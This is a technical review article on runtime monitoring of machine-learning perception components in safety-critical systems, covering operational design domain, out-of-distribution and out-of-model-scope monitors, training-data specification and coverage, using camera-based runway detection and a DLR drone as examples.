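# Runtime monitoring of safety-critical machine learning: specification, explainability and safety standards

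## What a runtime monitor does in a safety-critical system

A runtime monitor observes a machine-learning (ML) component while it operates and can reject the component's output. An ML component is a part of a system whose behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed, such as a detector that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera. The monitor examines the component's inputs, internal states or outputs and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the result. The system then switches to a fallback, which may be a simpler function, a safe state or a human who takes over.

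Such monitors matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. None of these systems is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe if its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting.

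In safety engineering, a failure model describes how a part can fail and how that failure spreads through the system. An integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function, according to the risk. On the usual four-level scale, the committee suggests level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

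### Why testing leaves errors in a learned component

A programmer writes a braking controller from a specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it, but nobody can write a comparable specification for recognising a runway in a photograph. The National Academies committee observes that for a learned component, the training examples take the place of the written specification. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image. Between the examples, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training inputs should receive an answer between their answers.

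Training is approximate too. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce error on the training data, but the error rarely reaches zero. Even if it did, the model could still be wrong about a new image. The model may also learn to rely on a coincidental pattern in the data. The committee cites a system that was built to tell bears from dogs but turned out to depend on snow in the background.

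For some conventional software, engineers can prove mathematically that the code meets its requirements. The equivalent methods for neural networks cover only narrow properties, such as resistance to pixel changes below a fixed size, and do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing instead. But testing measures the error rate only for conditions that resemble the test set. The committee found that developers cannot check, before deployment, the assumption that the data cover every important way in which the world will vary.

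The size of the remaining error is also a problem. The National Academies committee treats a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for labelling photographs, as excellent, while safety engineers expect failure rates below one in a billion from critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour, and a single misclassified video frame need not cause an accident. Still, the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, too large for any reasonable conversion to remove, and the committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

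Designers therefore have to assume that the component will sometimes be wrong in service. They also cannot count on it to signal its own mistakes, because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). That leaves fault tolerance, the old engineering idea of detecting an error while the system runs and recovering before it does harm.

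### The safety monitor of conventional engineering

Engineers used monitors of this sort long before neural networks were used in aircraft. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a thesis from LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, describes the classic design. The monitor is separate from the main control software, so that errors in that software do not spread to the monitor, and it has its own means of observing the system and intervening. Engineers keep it simple and assign it a high integrity level because it is the last barrier when everything else has failed.

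A runtime monitor's rules come from a hazard analysis. In one common method, HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), analysts apply guide words such as "more" or "late" to each element of the system and work out what harm each deviation could cause. They turn a serious hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold, and then into if-then rules that tie measurements to interventions.

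*Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot arm on a moving platform. The safety invariant is that the arm is folded or the platform's speed is below some threshold V0. To give the monitor time to act, the designers define warning states, from which the robot could pass directly into a state that violates the invariant. The monitor can brake if the arm is out and the speed is nearing V0, or lock the arm if it is folded and the platform is already moving fast. The hazard analysis for an industrial robot of this kind produced 13 invariants.

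The rules must also leave the robot able to work. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* gives the simple example of a mobile robot, which must still be able to move. When Masson let the folding arm's monitor use only a brake, the resulting rules were safe but kept the robot from entering harmless states as well as the dangerous one.

Researchers are still improving rule-based monitors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents one for robots that assemble parts alongside people. The monitor slows the robot on a warning, triggers a protective stop in danger, and triggers an emergency stop in an emergency. A computer proof checker confirmed, for representative states, that each response is the least restrictive the rules permit.

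However, proofs like these start from a measured state. Ferreira and colleagues note that conventional monitors often assume the perception system's output is correct. If a neural network supplies the distance to an obstacle, even a perfect braking rule will act on the network's mistakes.

It is also hard to write a rule that catches those mistakes. For a factory robot that must not hit people, a designer can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest object. Ferreira and colleagues contrast this with a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. The camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but no rule about the red, green and blue values of individual pixels will extract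 it. Rules about neuron values inside the network do not help much either. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, consider such rules opaque and uninformative for system safety, since no hazard analysis leads to a statement about what a particular neuron should do.

Engineers have turned instead to data-driven monitors. These build a statistical model of normal inputs or normal neural network activity from the training data, then flag deviations from it. They make errors of their own, so they lack much of the certainty that made conventional monitors attractive. They supplement rules about speed and distance rather than replace them.

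### Runway detection and the three types of monitor

Camera-based landing shows where each kind of monitor fits. The system works out the aircraft's position from how the runway appears in the image. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) divides this task into three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds key points inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and a third computes the position from those points, which it can do with ordinary geometry. If the detector puts the box on a taxiway, the second stage looks for corners in the wrong place, and the third computes a precise but false position.

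The images come from LARD (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset made up mostly of synthetic views of airports, with some labelled footage of real landings. Dario and colleagues trained a small runway detector on the synthetic images and fitted it with three monitors, one for each type in their classification.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a component should work. For the runway detector, these include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard markings, and an aircraft inside a landing cone that extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles out and spans 4 degrees either side of the approach line. An ODD monitor checks whether current conditions are within the ODD, to guard against use of the detector where it was not meant to work. It can take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude from inertial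 sensors. Because it mostly applies fixed rules to these data, engineers can verify and certify it much as they would a conventional monitor.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data, without using the model. It is meant to catch images that satisfy the ODD but differ from the training set. They may differ in appearance, such as through sensor noise (a covariate shift), or in content, such as an airport on an artificial island when every runway in the training set was surrounded by fields (a semantic shift). Dario and colleagues' version measures simple properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejects images with extreme values.

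An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the model's internal states or outputs to predict whether a given output is wrong. It is meant to catch the errors that remain when the conditions are right and the image looks ordinary. Because it relies on these states or outputs, it can act only after the model has at least partly processed the image, whereas ODD and OOD monitors can reject an image beforehand.

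These names vary in meaning across the literature. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) for evaluating monitors by whether they catch wrong answers rather than unusual inputs. Dario and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, keep that test but classify a monitor by the signals it uses. Many published "OOD detectors" use the network's internal features, so they count as OMS monitors under this classification. The newer usage is more practical for builders, who have to know where in the system a monitor will sit.

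### How the three domains overlap

Each type of monitor corresponds to a set of images that the camera could deliver. The ODD contains the images that meet the stated conditions. The training distribution contains those that resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as every input x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer, so a different network trained on the same images would have a different scope.

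Dario and colleagues draw the ODD as the largest region and place the training distribution and the model scope inside it, where the two partly overlap. This nesting is a choice. A dataset may well contain images from outside the ODD, and a model may be right about some of them. The authors place the training distribution inside because safety authorities recommend collecting data that represent the ODD, and they disregard correct answers outside it because the model should not receive such images at all. Five regions result, each with an imagined runway image:

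| Region | Example image | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | The aircraft is 10 degrees to the side of the approach line | The ODD monitor rejects the image |
| Inside the ODD, unlike the training data, model wrong | Low sun washes out the markings and the box lands on a taxiway | The OOD monitor rejects the image; the OMS monitor may also catch the error |
| Inside the ODD, unlike the training data, model right | The picture is overexposed, but the box fits the runway | The system should use the output, though an OOD monitor will tend to reject it |
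| Like the training data, model right | A clear-day approach, and the box fits the runway | All monitors accept |
| Like the training data, model wrong | An equally ordinary approach, but the box covers half the runway | The OMS monitor rejects the output |

The third and fifth rows show why resemblance to the training data is an imperfect guide to safety. Guérin and colleagues give real examples of both with an image classifier. The classifier correctly recognised a cat in a heavily brightened picture, but a perfect OOD monitor would have rejected that prediction. The classifier also misclassified an unaltered test picture of a frog, and the same monitor would have accepted the error.

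The edge of the training distribution is hard to locate. In the same demonstration, one step of brightening cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. The classifier was still right about most of the brightened pictures, and the definition does not settle whether they count as out of distribution.

The boundary between monitor types can shift in practice. By Dario and colleagues' definition, for example, a foggy approach violates the ODD. But LARD has no weather data, so their ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor has to handle fog. An ODD monitor can enforce only conditions that the sensors measure, however carefully those conditions are specified.

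The model scope is sharply defined, but nobody knows during a landing whether a given image lies inside it, since that would require the true answer. An OMS monitor has to infer an error from indirect signs inside the model, and a degraded image can disturb those signs as well as the answer. Checks on position or brightness do not depend on the model's behaviour, which is a good reason to combine them with OMS monitors. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, each type of monitor caught some errors that the others missed, but combining them also produced more false alarms.

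### The order of the work

Designers first specify the operating conditions and the training data, because ODD and OOD monitors need these to compare inputs against. They then choose monitors that match the threats found in their hazard analysis. Next, they set the alarm thresholds and test them on labelled data, counting the errors caught, the errors missed and the correct outputs rejected.

An alarm is useful only if the system can reach a safe state. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), the monitor stops a nuclear-inspection robot that comes too close to an obstacle. But stopping in a hazardous spot may not be safe, and an aircraft on approach cannot stop at all, so the team must also design the response to an alarm. It must then justify the whole arrangement in a safety case, to the integrity level that the applicable standard requires. After release, the team must keep checking for drift, a change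 over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer, because drift can degrade a model that passed every earlier test.

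## Specifying the operating conditions and the training data

The operating conditions and the data requirements should both follow from the hazard analysis, so that an engineer can trace a possible accident to the value that triggers the alarm.

### From a hazard to an alarm limit

In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked engineers why these are hard to specify. In a 2024 extension of the study, the team uses image brightness to show how the two are linked. If a detector cannot identify an object in a very dark image, developers can require a minimum brightness for the training data. At runtime, a monitor then computes the average brightness of incoming images and raises an alarm if it drops below the same minimum.

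For the runway detector, the chain could look like this, with b as the brightness limit:

| Step | Runway detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | In poor light the detector puts its box on a taxiway, and the system computes a false position |
| Operating condition | The aircraft lands in clear daylight |
| Data requirement | Training images cover every average brightness from b upwards, and test images also go somewhat below b |
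| Monitor condition | The monitor raises an alarm when average brightness falls below b |

Turning "clear daylight" into a brightness value takes the most judgement. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes this translation for camera-based landing. Developers translate a weather condition for the aircraft into a range of contrast or brightness for the image, and they must justify the translation because average brightness is a crude substitute for visibility. A bright sky above a dark runway can produce the same average as an evenly lit scene, in which case the alarm would not go off.

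To set the brightness limit b, the team has to measure the detector's error rate at successive brightness levels and find where it becomes unacceptable, so the test images must extend below the limit. The team should not just use the brightness of the darkest training image, because that depends on which images happened to be collected. If the chain from hazard to limit is documented and the alarm later sounds too often at dusk, engineers can see which hazard the limit guards against before they relax it.

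### What engineers find difficult

Heyn and colleagues conducted ten interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each. The five participating companies were a telecommunications firm, a car manufacturer, a developer of automated driving, a maker of industrial cameras and a small company that optimises neural networks for connected devices. The interviewees included function developers, a data scientist, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, as well as two academic researchers who had worked in industry. From 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors, the team derived 17 themes in six groups:

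| Group | Themes | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explainability | No access to the model's inner states; no failure models; protection of intellectual property | Monitors |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Unclear metrics or limits; unclear measure of confidence | Monitors |
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Disconnection from requirements; ingrained selection habits; unclear completeness criteria; unclear measure of variety | Data, and for variety also monitors |
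| Overhead of monitoring | Limited computing resources; timing requirements; fewer correct detections | Monitors |
| Unclear design domain | Domain depends on the available data; uncertain context | Data |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Focus on process over technical solutions; no guidance on probabilistic effects in software; safety case that rests only on the monitor | Both |

One interviewee had agreed to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?", and wanted to know the same about rain and snow. A third doubted that a good measure of variety in the data exists. Six of the ten interviewees said that data selection had drifted from the system's requirements partly because there were no completeness criteria and no requirements on variety.

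A company can use a monitor to pick out useful new training images during operation, but without a measure of how varied its training data is, it cannot tell which images would add anything. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for runtime checks, and five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for ML. One interviewee objected to the common remedy of relying on the monitor alone for safety, and thought that the model and monitor should provide it together.

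The researchers made five recommendations, the last of them in the 2024 extension:

- Avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, which keeps engineers from seeing inside a supplier's model.
- Relate a model's confidence scores to its measured performance before a monitor relies on them.
- Replace ingrained habits of data selection with a systematic process tied to requirements.
- Divide the safety requirements between model and monitor, so that the monitor needs less computing power and restricts the model less.
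- Plan training data and monitors as parts of the system architecture from the start.

In November 2023, the team surveyed six requirements-engineering experts about these ideas at a meeting of another automotive research project. All six agreed with the advice on confidence scores. Five agreed with the advice on data selection, and five with the advice on architecture. Four supported looser protection of intellectual property and one opposed it. Only three agreed with dividing the safety requirements, while the others were neutral. All six agreed that the field needs new ways to specify variety and completeness.

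This is a small sample, and none of the five companies builds aircraft. Contacts at the companies helped choose the interviewees. The 13 people who reviewed the themes all belonged to one EU research project, and three of them had also given interviews. The study is therefore good evidence that these problems occur, but it cannot show how common they are. The survey measured opinion, and nobody tested whether the recommendations work.

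### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

Several groups have since worked on the problem of unclear design domains. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) divide an operational design domain (ODD) into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists parameters, such as altitude or speed, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on one another; for example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

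Searching by type helps to find the parameters. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) use three types in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Environmental parameters, such as rain or brightness, are external to the aircraft, while operational parameters, such as pitch and altitude, are internal to it. System health parameters state whether the component must still work after, say, a sensor failure.

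*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026), also from DLR, records the result in a table that both people and software can read. Each row lists an attribute, whether the ODD includes or excludes it, its values, their expected distribution and the sensor that supplies them. The sensor column is especially useful for monitoring because an empty cell shows that an ODD monitor cannot check that condition directly. Any attribute missing from the table counts as irrelevant to the system, and the team must validate that assumption.

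Dependencies between parameters are harder to specify than the range of each parameter. LARD's original landing cone allows the same roll angles at every distance, and Bougacha and colleagues consider some of the resulting landing scenarios unrealistic. In their revised cone, the aircraft may roll up to 30 degrees either way when it is 4,500 to 6,000 metres from the runway threshold, but only 10 degrees within the last 2,500 metres. An ODD monitor based on the revised cone must therefore check the roll angle against the limit for the aircraft's current distance.

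Christensen and colleagues consider the dependencies in complex processes such as weather almost impossible to define in advance, so they derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition is the centre of a bell-shaped function, αᵢ, that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into one score, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), which is high when condition x lies close to at least one recorded condition. If the score reaches a threshold, x belongs to the ODD. Developers set the threshold using held-out data and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also supply examples from outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions that contribute most until those examples fall below the threshold.

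The resulting region can have any shape, so it can capture dependencies that a list of ranges would miss. But it shows where data exist, which may differ from where the system should work. If a team also trained on the same data, a completeness check against this ODD would pass almost automatically.

Heyn's interviewees observed that even an ODD written by experts tends to be narrowed to fit the data. Cappi and colleagues limited the landing system to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Kaakai and colleagues describe an example take-off function meant for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data from below sea level, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, and the surrounding system has to handle the lower altitudes.

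Such a restriction is reasonable if the team declares it and can enforce it, which the runway detector's ODD monitor cannot do for weather.

### Errors that a range check misses

Kaakai and colleagues also sort data points by their position relative to the ODD. Nominal points lie in its interior. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a feasible corner case lies at a vertex of the ODD, where limits meet. The model must behave correctly on all three kinds. Outliers lie outside the ODD, and an ODD monitor can detect them if it measures the relevant parameter.

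Two other categories are harder to detect because the values look normal. An "inlier" is an error that falls inside the ODD, such as a distance recorded in the wrong unit. A "novelty" lies inside the ODD according to the listed parameters but would fall outside if the list were complete. Suppose the landing ODD omitted weather. A foggy approach on the correct path would then pass every range check, although nobody designed the detector for fog.

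A specification can also be too narrow. In the take-off example, the specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. If the function is meant to serve these aircraft, the limit is too low, and a monitor that enforces it will reject valid conditions. Repeated alarms of this kind may indicate a fault in the specification rather than in the model.

### What a data specification contains

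Data requirements apply to whole datasets. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, derives them from the safety requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy (including labelling).

Relevance means that the data match the intended use. Training images for a car should be taken from where the camera will sit on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road. For the runway detector, the main concern is whether synthetic images resemble real ones. Cappi and colleagues left that comparison for future work, and later results suggest that it matters. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, it worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the four other sources they tried.

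Completeness means that the data cover the variation expected in operation. One example in AMLAS requires road images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. This only partly answers the interviewees' question, because it specifies the conditions but not the amount of data.

Balance concerns how many samples fall into each class or condition. AMLAS cites a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6 percent of its training data came from men. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on the smaller group because that group contributes little to the average.

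Training data must be labelled precisely enough to meet the safety requirement. If a system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the labellers need to know which part of a pedestrian to mark. AMLAS suggests the point closest to the roadway. How labellers settle disagreements also matters. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors after three specialists resolved their differences through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

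AMLAS calls for separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the model fail and keeps its data hidden from the developers, who might otherwise fix the model's errors on individual images without removing the underlying weakness. If any dataset falls short of the requirements, the team must explain why that is acceptable.

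### How much darkness is enough

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, distinguish completeness (whether the relevant combinations of conditions appear in the data) from representativeness (whether the data follow the expected distribution). They check representativeness first because correcting a distribution requires new data, and new data change which combinations are present.

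The expected distribution of each parameter should come from real operations if records exist. Otherwise developers use reference simulations, then a physically plausible assumption, and finally experts or existing standards. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. Under this approach, the share of dark images should match the share of landings made in the dark.

Stefani and colleagues compare the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the expected share of cases in bin x and Q(x) is the share in the dataset. The divergence is zero when the distributions match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They offer these thresholds as engineering guidance because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires evidence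 of representativeness but sets no numerical threshold.

These ranges allow rare conditions to be underrepresented. Suppose 5 percent of landings take place at dusk but only 1 percent of the images show dusk. The divergence is about 0.04, which counts as excellent, even though dusk has only a fifth of its proper share. If a condition occurs in 1 percent of landings and never appears in the data, the divergence is still only about 0.08 with the paper's small value for empty bins, which counts as good. The completeness check would detect the missing condition but not the shortage of dusk images.

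For a safety claim, the number of dark test images matters more than their share. If a detector makes no errors on 300 independent dark images, its error rate in the dark is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 30 images, the limit is about 10 percent. A team can therefore calculate how many test images it needs from the tolerable error rate in its hazard analysis. No comparable formula exists for training images. Heyn and colleagues note that developers find the necessary training data through experience and experiment.

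### Auditing the landing dataset

LARD is a good test of these ideas because its creators declared an ODD and recorded the aircraft's position and attitude for every synthetic image. Dario and colleagues checked LARD's 12,212 training images against the six parameters of the landing cone and found that only 7,868 (64 percent) were inside it.

This finding can be true even though Cappi and colleagues reported that the training positions span the whole cone, because other images can lie outside it. They also plotted only position, and an image can fail on attitude alone. Some failures may also come from how the generator combines rotations. In describing the revised dataset, Bougacha and colleagues explain that rolling or pitching the simulated aircraft can change its yaw relative to the runway, so a pose generated within the limits may fail a later check. They added tolerance margins to allow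 for this.

A data audit should therefore confirm that every part of the ODD has data and that every image belongs to the ODD. It also needs an independent reference. For some image properties, Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with LARD's test set, which they assumed to represent the ODD faithfully. Dario and colleagues later found that the synthetic test set also contains images from outside the ODD.

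Images that do not belong in the training set affect the monitors as well as the detector. Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor takes its alarm limits from the most extreme values among the training images, so stray images can shift those limits. Dario and colleagues removed all 4,344 stray images before training.

However, removing all training data from outside the ODD may remove too much. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the revised ODD and another on those runways plus others just outside it. Of 8,178 runways in this outer band, the first detector found 57 percent and the second 95 percent. Inside the ODD, the second scored lower on a standard accuracy measure (0.63 against 0.70), partly because the measure counts detections in the outer band as false. Position sensors are never exact, so an ODD monitor will sometimes accept an aircraft that is slightly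 outside the cone. This is a reason to train on a margin around the ODD, as long as the team labels the data from that margin and reports results inside the ODD separately.

The remaining 7,868 images may sound like plenty. To see how well they could cover the cone, one can divide each parameter's range into five equal bins:

| Parameter | Declared range | Width of one bin |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 0.58 nautical miles |
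| Vertical path angle | −3.8 to −2.2 degrees | 0.32 degrees |
| Lateral path angle | −4 to 4 degrees | 1.6 degrees |
| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees | 4 degrees |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees | 1.6 degrees |
| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees | 4 degrees |

Six parameters with five bins each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, about two for every remaining image. Even if no two images shared a combination, almost half would be empty. If each image were equally likely to fall in any combination, about 60 percent would be empty, and filling them all would take roughly 160,000 images. Yet an ODD monitor that checks the six ranges separately will accept an aircraft in any of the 15,625 combinations.

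The bins are also coarse. In the bin nearest the runway, the farthest point is about eight times as far away as the closest, so the runway's apparent size varies by roughly the same factor. Narrower bins would separate these views but increase the number of combinations. Adding weather and time of day, with five levels each, would raise the total to 390,625.

A dataset can also include too few airports. Dario and colleagues set aside five runways for validation, which left 6,410 training images of only 22 runways. They split the data by runway because images of the same runway are very similar. This similarity also means that the dataset provides much less information about unfamiliar airports than the image count suggests. The revised LARD contains about 110,000 images of close to 980 runways. But it has at most about 30,000 distinct aircraft poses, because it was planned with 30 poses per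 runway, rendered with five image generators.

A claim that a dataset "covers the landing cone" therefore means little unless the team also states the parameters, the bins and how many parameters it combined. In a similar example from AMLAS, 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion produce 16,856 combinations. According to AMLAS, full completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so the team should identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine safety. If the team cannot justify a gap, it can collect more data, or remove those conditions from the ODD and have the monitor reject them.

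### What pairwise coverage can and cannot replace

Software testers also face too many combinations of values to test them all, so they often cover only every pair. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this approach to datasets. It defines coverage as the number of t-way combinations in the data divided by the number of valid ones, where t is the number of parameters in each combination. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage (t = 2) of ODD parameters.

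The landing cone has 15 pairs of parameters, each with 25 combinations of bins, for a total of 375 combinations. If the 7,868 images were spread evenly, each of these combinations would have about 315 images, and each of the 2,500 three-way combinations would have about 63. Pairwise coverage is thus a realistic target, and a missing combination is a clear reason to collect more data. There is some evidence that this is worth the effort, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model.

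A related measure is the share of combinations in one dataset that never occur in another. When test data are compared with training data, zero means that the training data contain every combination in the test data, and one means that they contain none. A team can also apply it to images collected in service to see whether the aircraft is encountering combinations absent from training.

But a dataset can cover every pair and still be very sparse. Because each image covers 15 pairs, 25 carefully chosen images can cover all 375 and leave 15,600 of the full combinations empty. In conventional software, one test per pair is often informative because a fault triggered by two settings usually appears every time they occur together. A neural network may be right about one image and wrong about another from the same bins, so a single example gives little information about its error rate.

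Some hazards arise only when more than two conditions combine. AMLAS describes a car using high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. A dataset could contain every pair of these conditions without containing all of them together. Covering every combination is unattainable, so the team can require coverage of every pair instead, but it still needs enough images taken in each important condition and a verification set that concentrates on dangerous combinations.

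Coverage measures also cannot detect a parameter that is missing from the list. The figures above all describe the aircraft's position and orientation, so they would stay the same if fog covered half of the runways.

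## Monitoring the inputs

ODD and OOD monitors both act before the model runs, so a team can build and test them without it.

### Turning the operating conditions into rules

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe how DLR tested both kinds of monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone's detector looks for people on the landing site, since the aircraft must not descend onto anyone. The team gave the detector narrower limits than the aircraft:

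| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the detector | Where the monitor gets the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Velocity from the flight controller |
| Camera angle | −45 to 45 degrees | −10 to 10 degrees | The drone's attitude |
| Location | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |
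| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | None listed | No sensor |

Each of the detector's limits relates to something that affects the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed causes motion blur, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline. The background is plain over the airfield but includes trees, streets and cars beyond it. The team set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, not from a measured error rate at each altitude or speed.

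The monitor has to calculate some values before it can check them. Satellite navigation gives altitude relative to an idealised model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracts the terrain elevation at the drone's position to get its height above the ground. It can then raise an alarm if, for example, h < 20, h > 50, v > 10 or |c| > 10, where h is the height in metres, v the speed in metres per second and c the camera angle in degrees.

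Engineers can write such rules in a formal language, which gives each rule a single mathematical meaning. DLR used RTLola, a language for data streams. The engineer declares the incoming streams, defines new streams computed from them, and states the conditions that trigger an alarm. R2U2, a monitor used in another project for aircraft taxiing, uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "within T seconds".

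DLR's waypoint check, for example, required the drone to come within a distance ε of its next waypoint before a timer ran out. In temporal logic, the rule could be written as □(start → ◇[0,T] |p − w| < ε), which means that whenever a leg of the route starts, the distance between position p and waypoint w must fall below ε within T seconds. During the test flight, this check flagged waypoint 4, which the drone reached late, and waypoint 9, which it never approached closely enough.

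Engineers can verify rules like these in ways that are not possible for the learned detector. Each rule has the same form as its requirement, so a reviewer can compare "20 to 50 m" directly with the code. Testers can try values on either side of each limit, and a program can examine all 16 combinations of four pass-or-fail checks. Software can also show that two rules never contradict each other, or calculate before takeoff how much memory a rule needs.

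Such a proof covers the rule but not the measurements or the choice of limits. If the terrain map is wrong by 5 metres, a drone at 53 metres can appear to be at 48.

The monitor's limits must also match those used in testing. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta propose a single formal model of the ODD from which engineers derive the simulated test scenarios and the monitor's rules. They also plan to convert the model to OpenODD, a standard format, so other tools can read it.

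### Comparing simple image properties

An ODD monitor cannot detect a dirty lens if every sensor reading is normal. For problems like this, the DLR team asked experts in machine perception which image properties to watch, and chose four:

| Property | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
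| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i | Low contrast |
| Edge amount | Share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a filter that responds to sharp changes | Blur |

All four values lie between 0 and 1. The team calculates them for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property, with density on that interval proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1), where a and b set the curve's shape. The team then picks a quantile as the cutoff, such as the one that marks off the most extreme 1 percent, and the monitor flags any image with a property beyond it.

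Several checks produce more false alarms than one. If each of the four properties flags 1 percent of ordinary images and they are independent, an ordinary image passes all four with probability 0.99⁴ = 0.961, so about 3.9 percent of ordinary images raise an alarm. If the team cuts off 1 percent at both ends of each curve, each property flags 2 percent and the total rises to 7.8 percent. To keep the total near 1 percent, each property can flag only 0.25 percent. In practice the properties are not independent, but the total can never exceed the sum of the separate rates.

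These figures also assume that ordinary images in service follow the fitted curves. Dario and colleagues applied the method to runway images. They mention 1 percent as a possible cut-off, but their monitor rejected 19 percent of 2,212 uncorrupted test images. Some of these images lay outside the landing cone, but they also showed 79 runways that were absent from training. The training set contained only 22 runways, so the curves probably describe those places too narrowly.

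Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images and ran the monitor again. The first row shows the uncorrupted images for comparison:

| Corruption | Images on which the detector was wrong | Images the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Light Gaussian noise | 32% | almost 100% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% |
| Light frosted blur | 27% | 20% |
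| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% |

The monitor reacted strongly to noise and defocus. It barely reacted to medium frosted blur, although the detector's error rate had nearly doubled, which suggests that this distortion leaves the four properties within their usual ranges. In heavy fog it rejected almost every image, even though the detector was still correct on about 71 percent of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that for mild changes in appearance, designers may prefer a model that copes with the change to a monitor that flags it.

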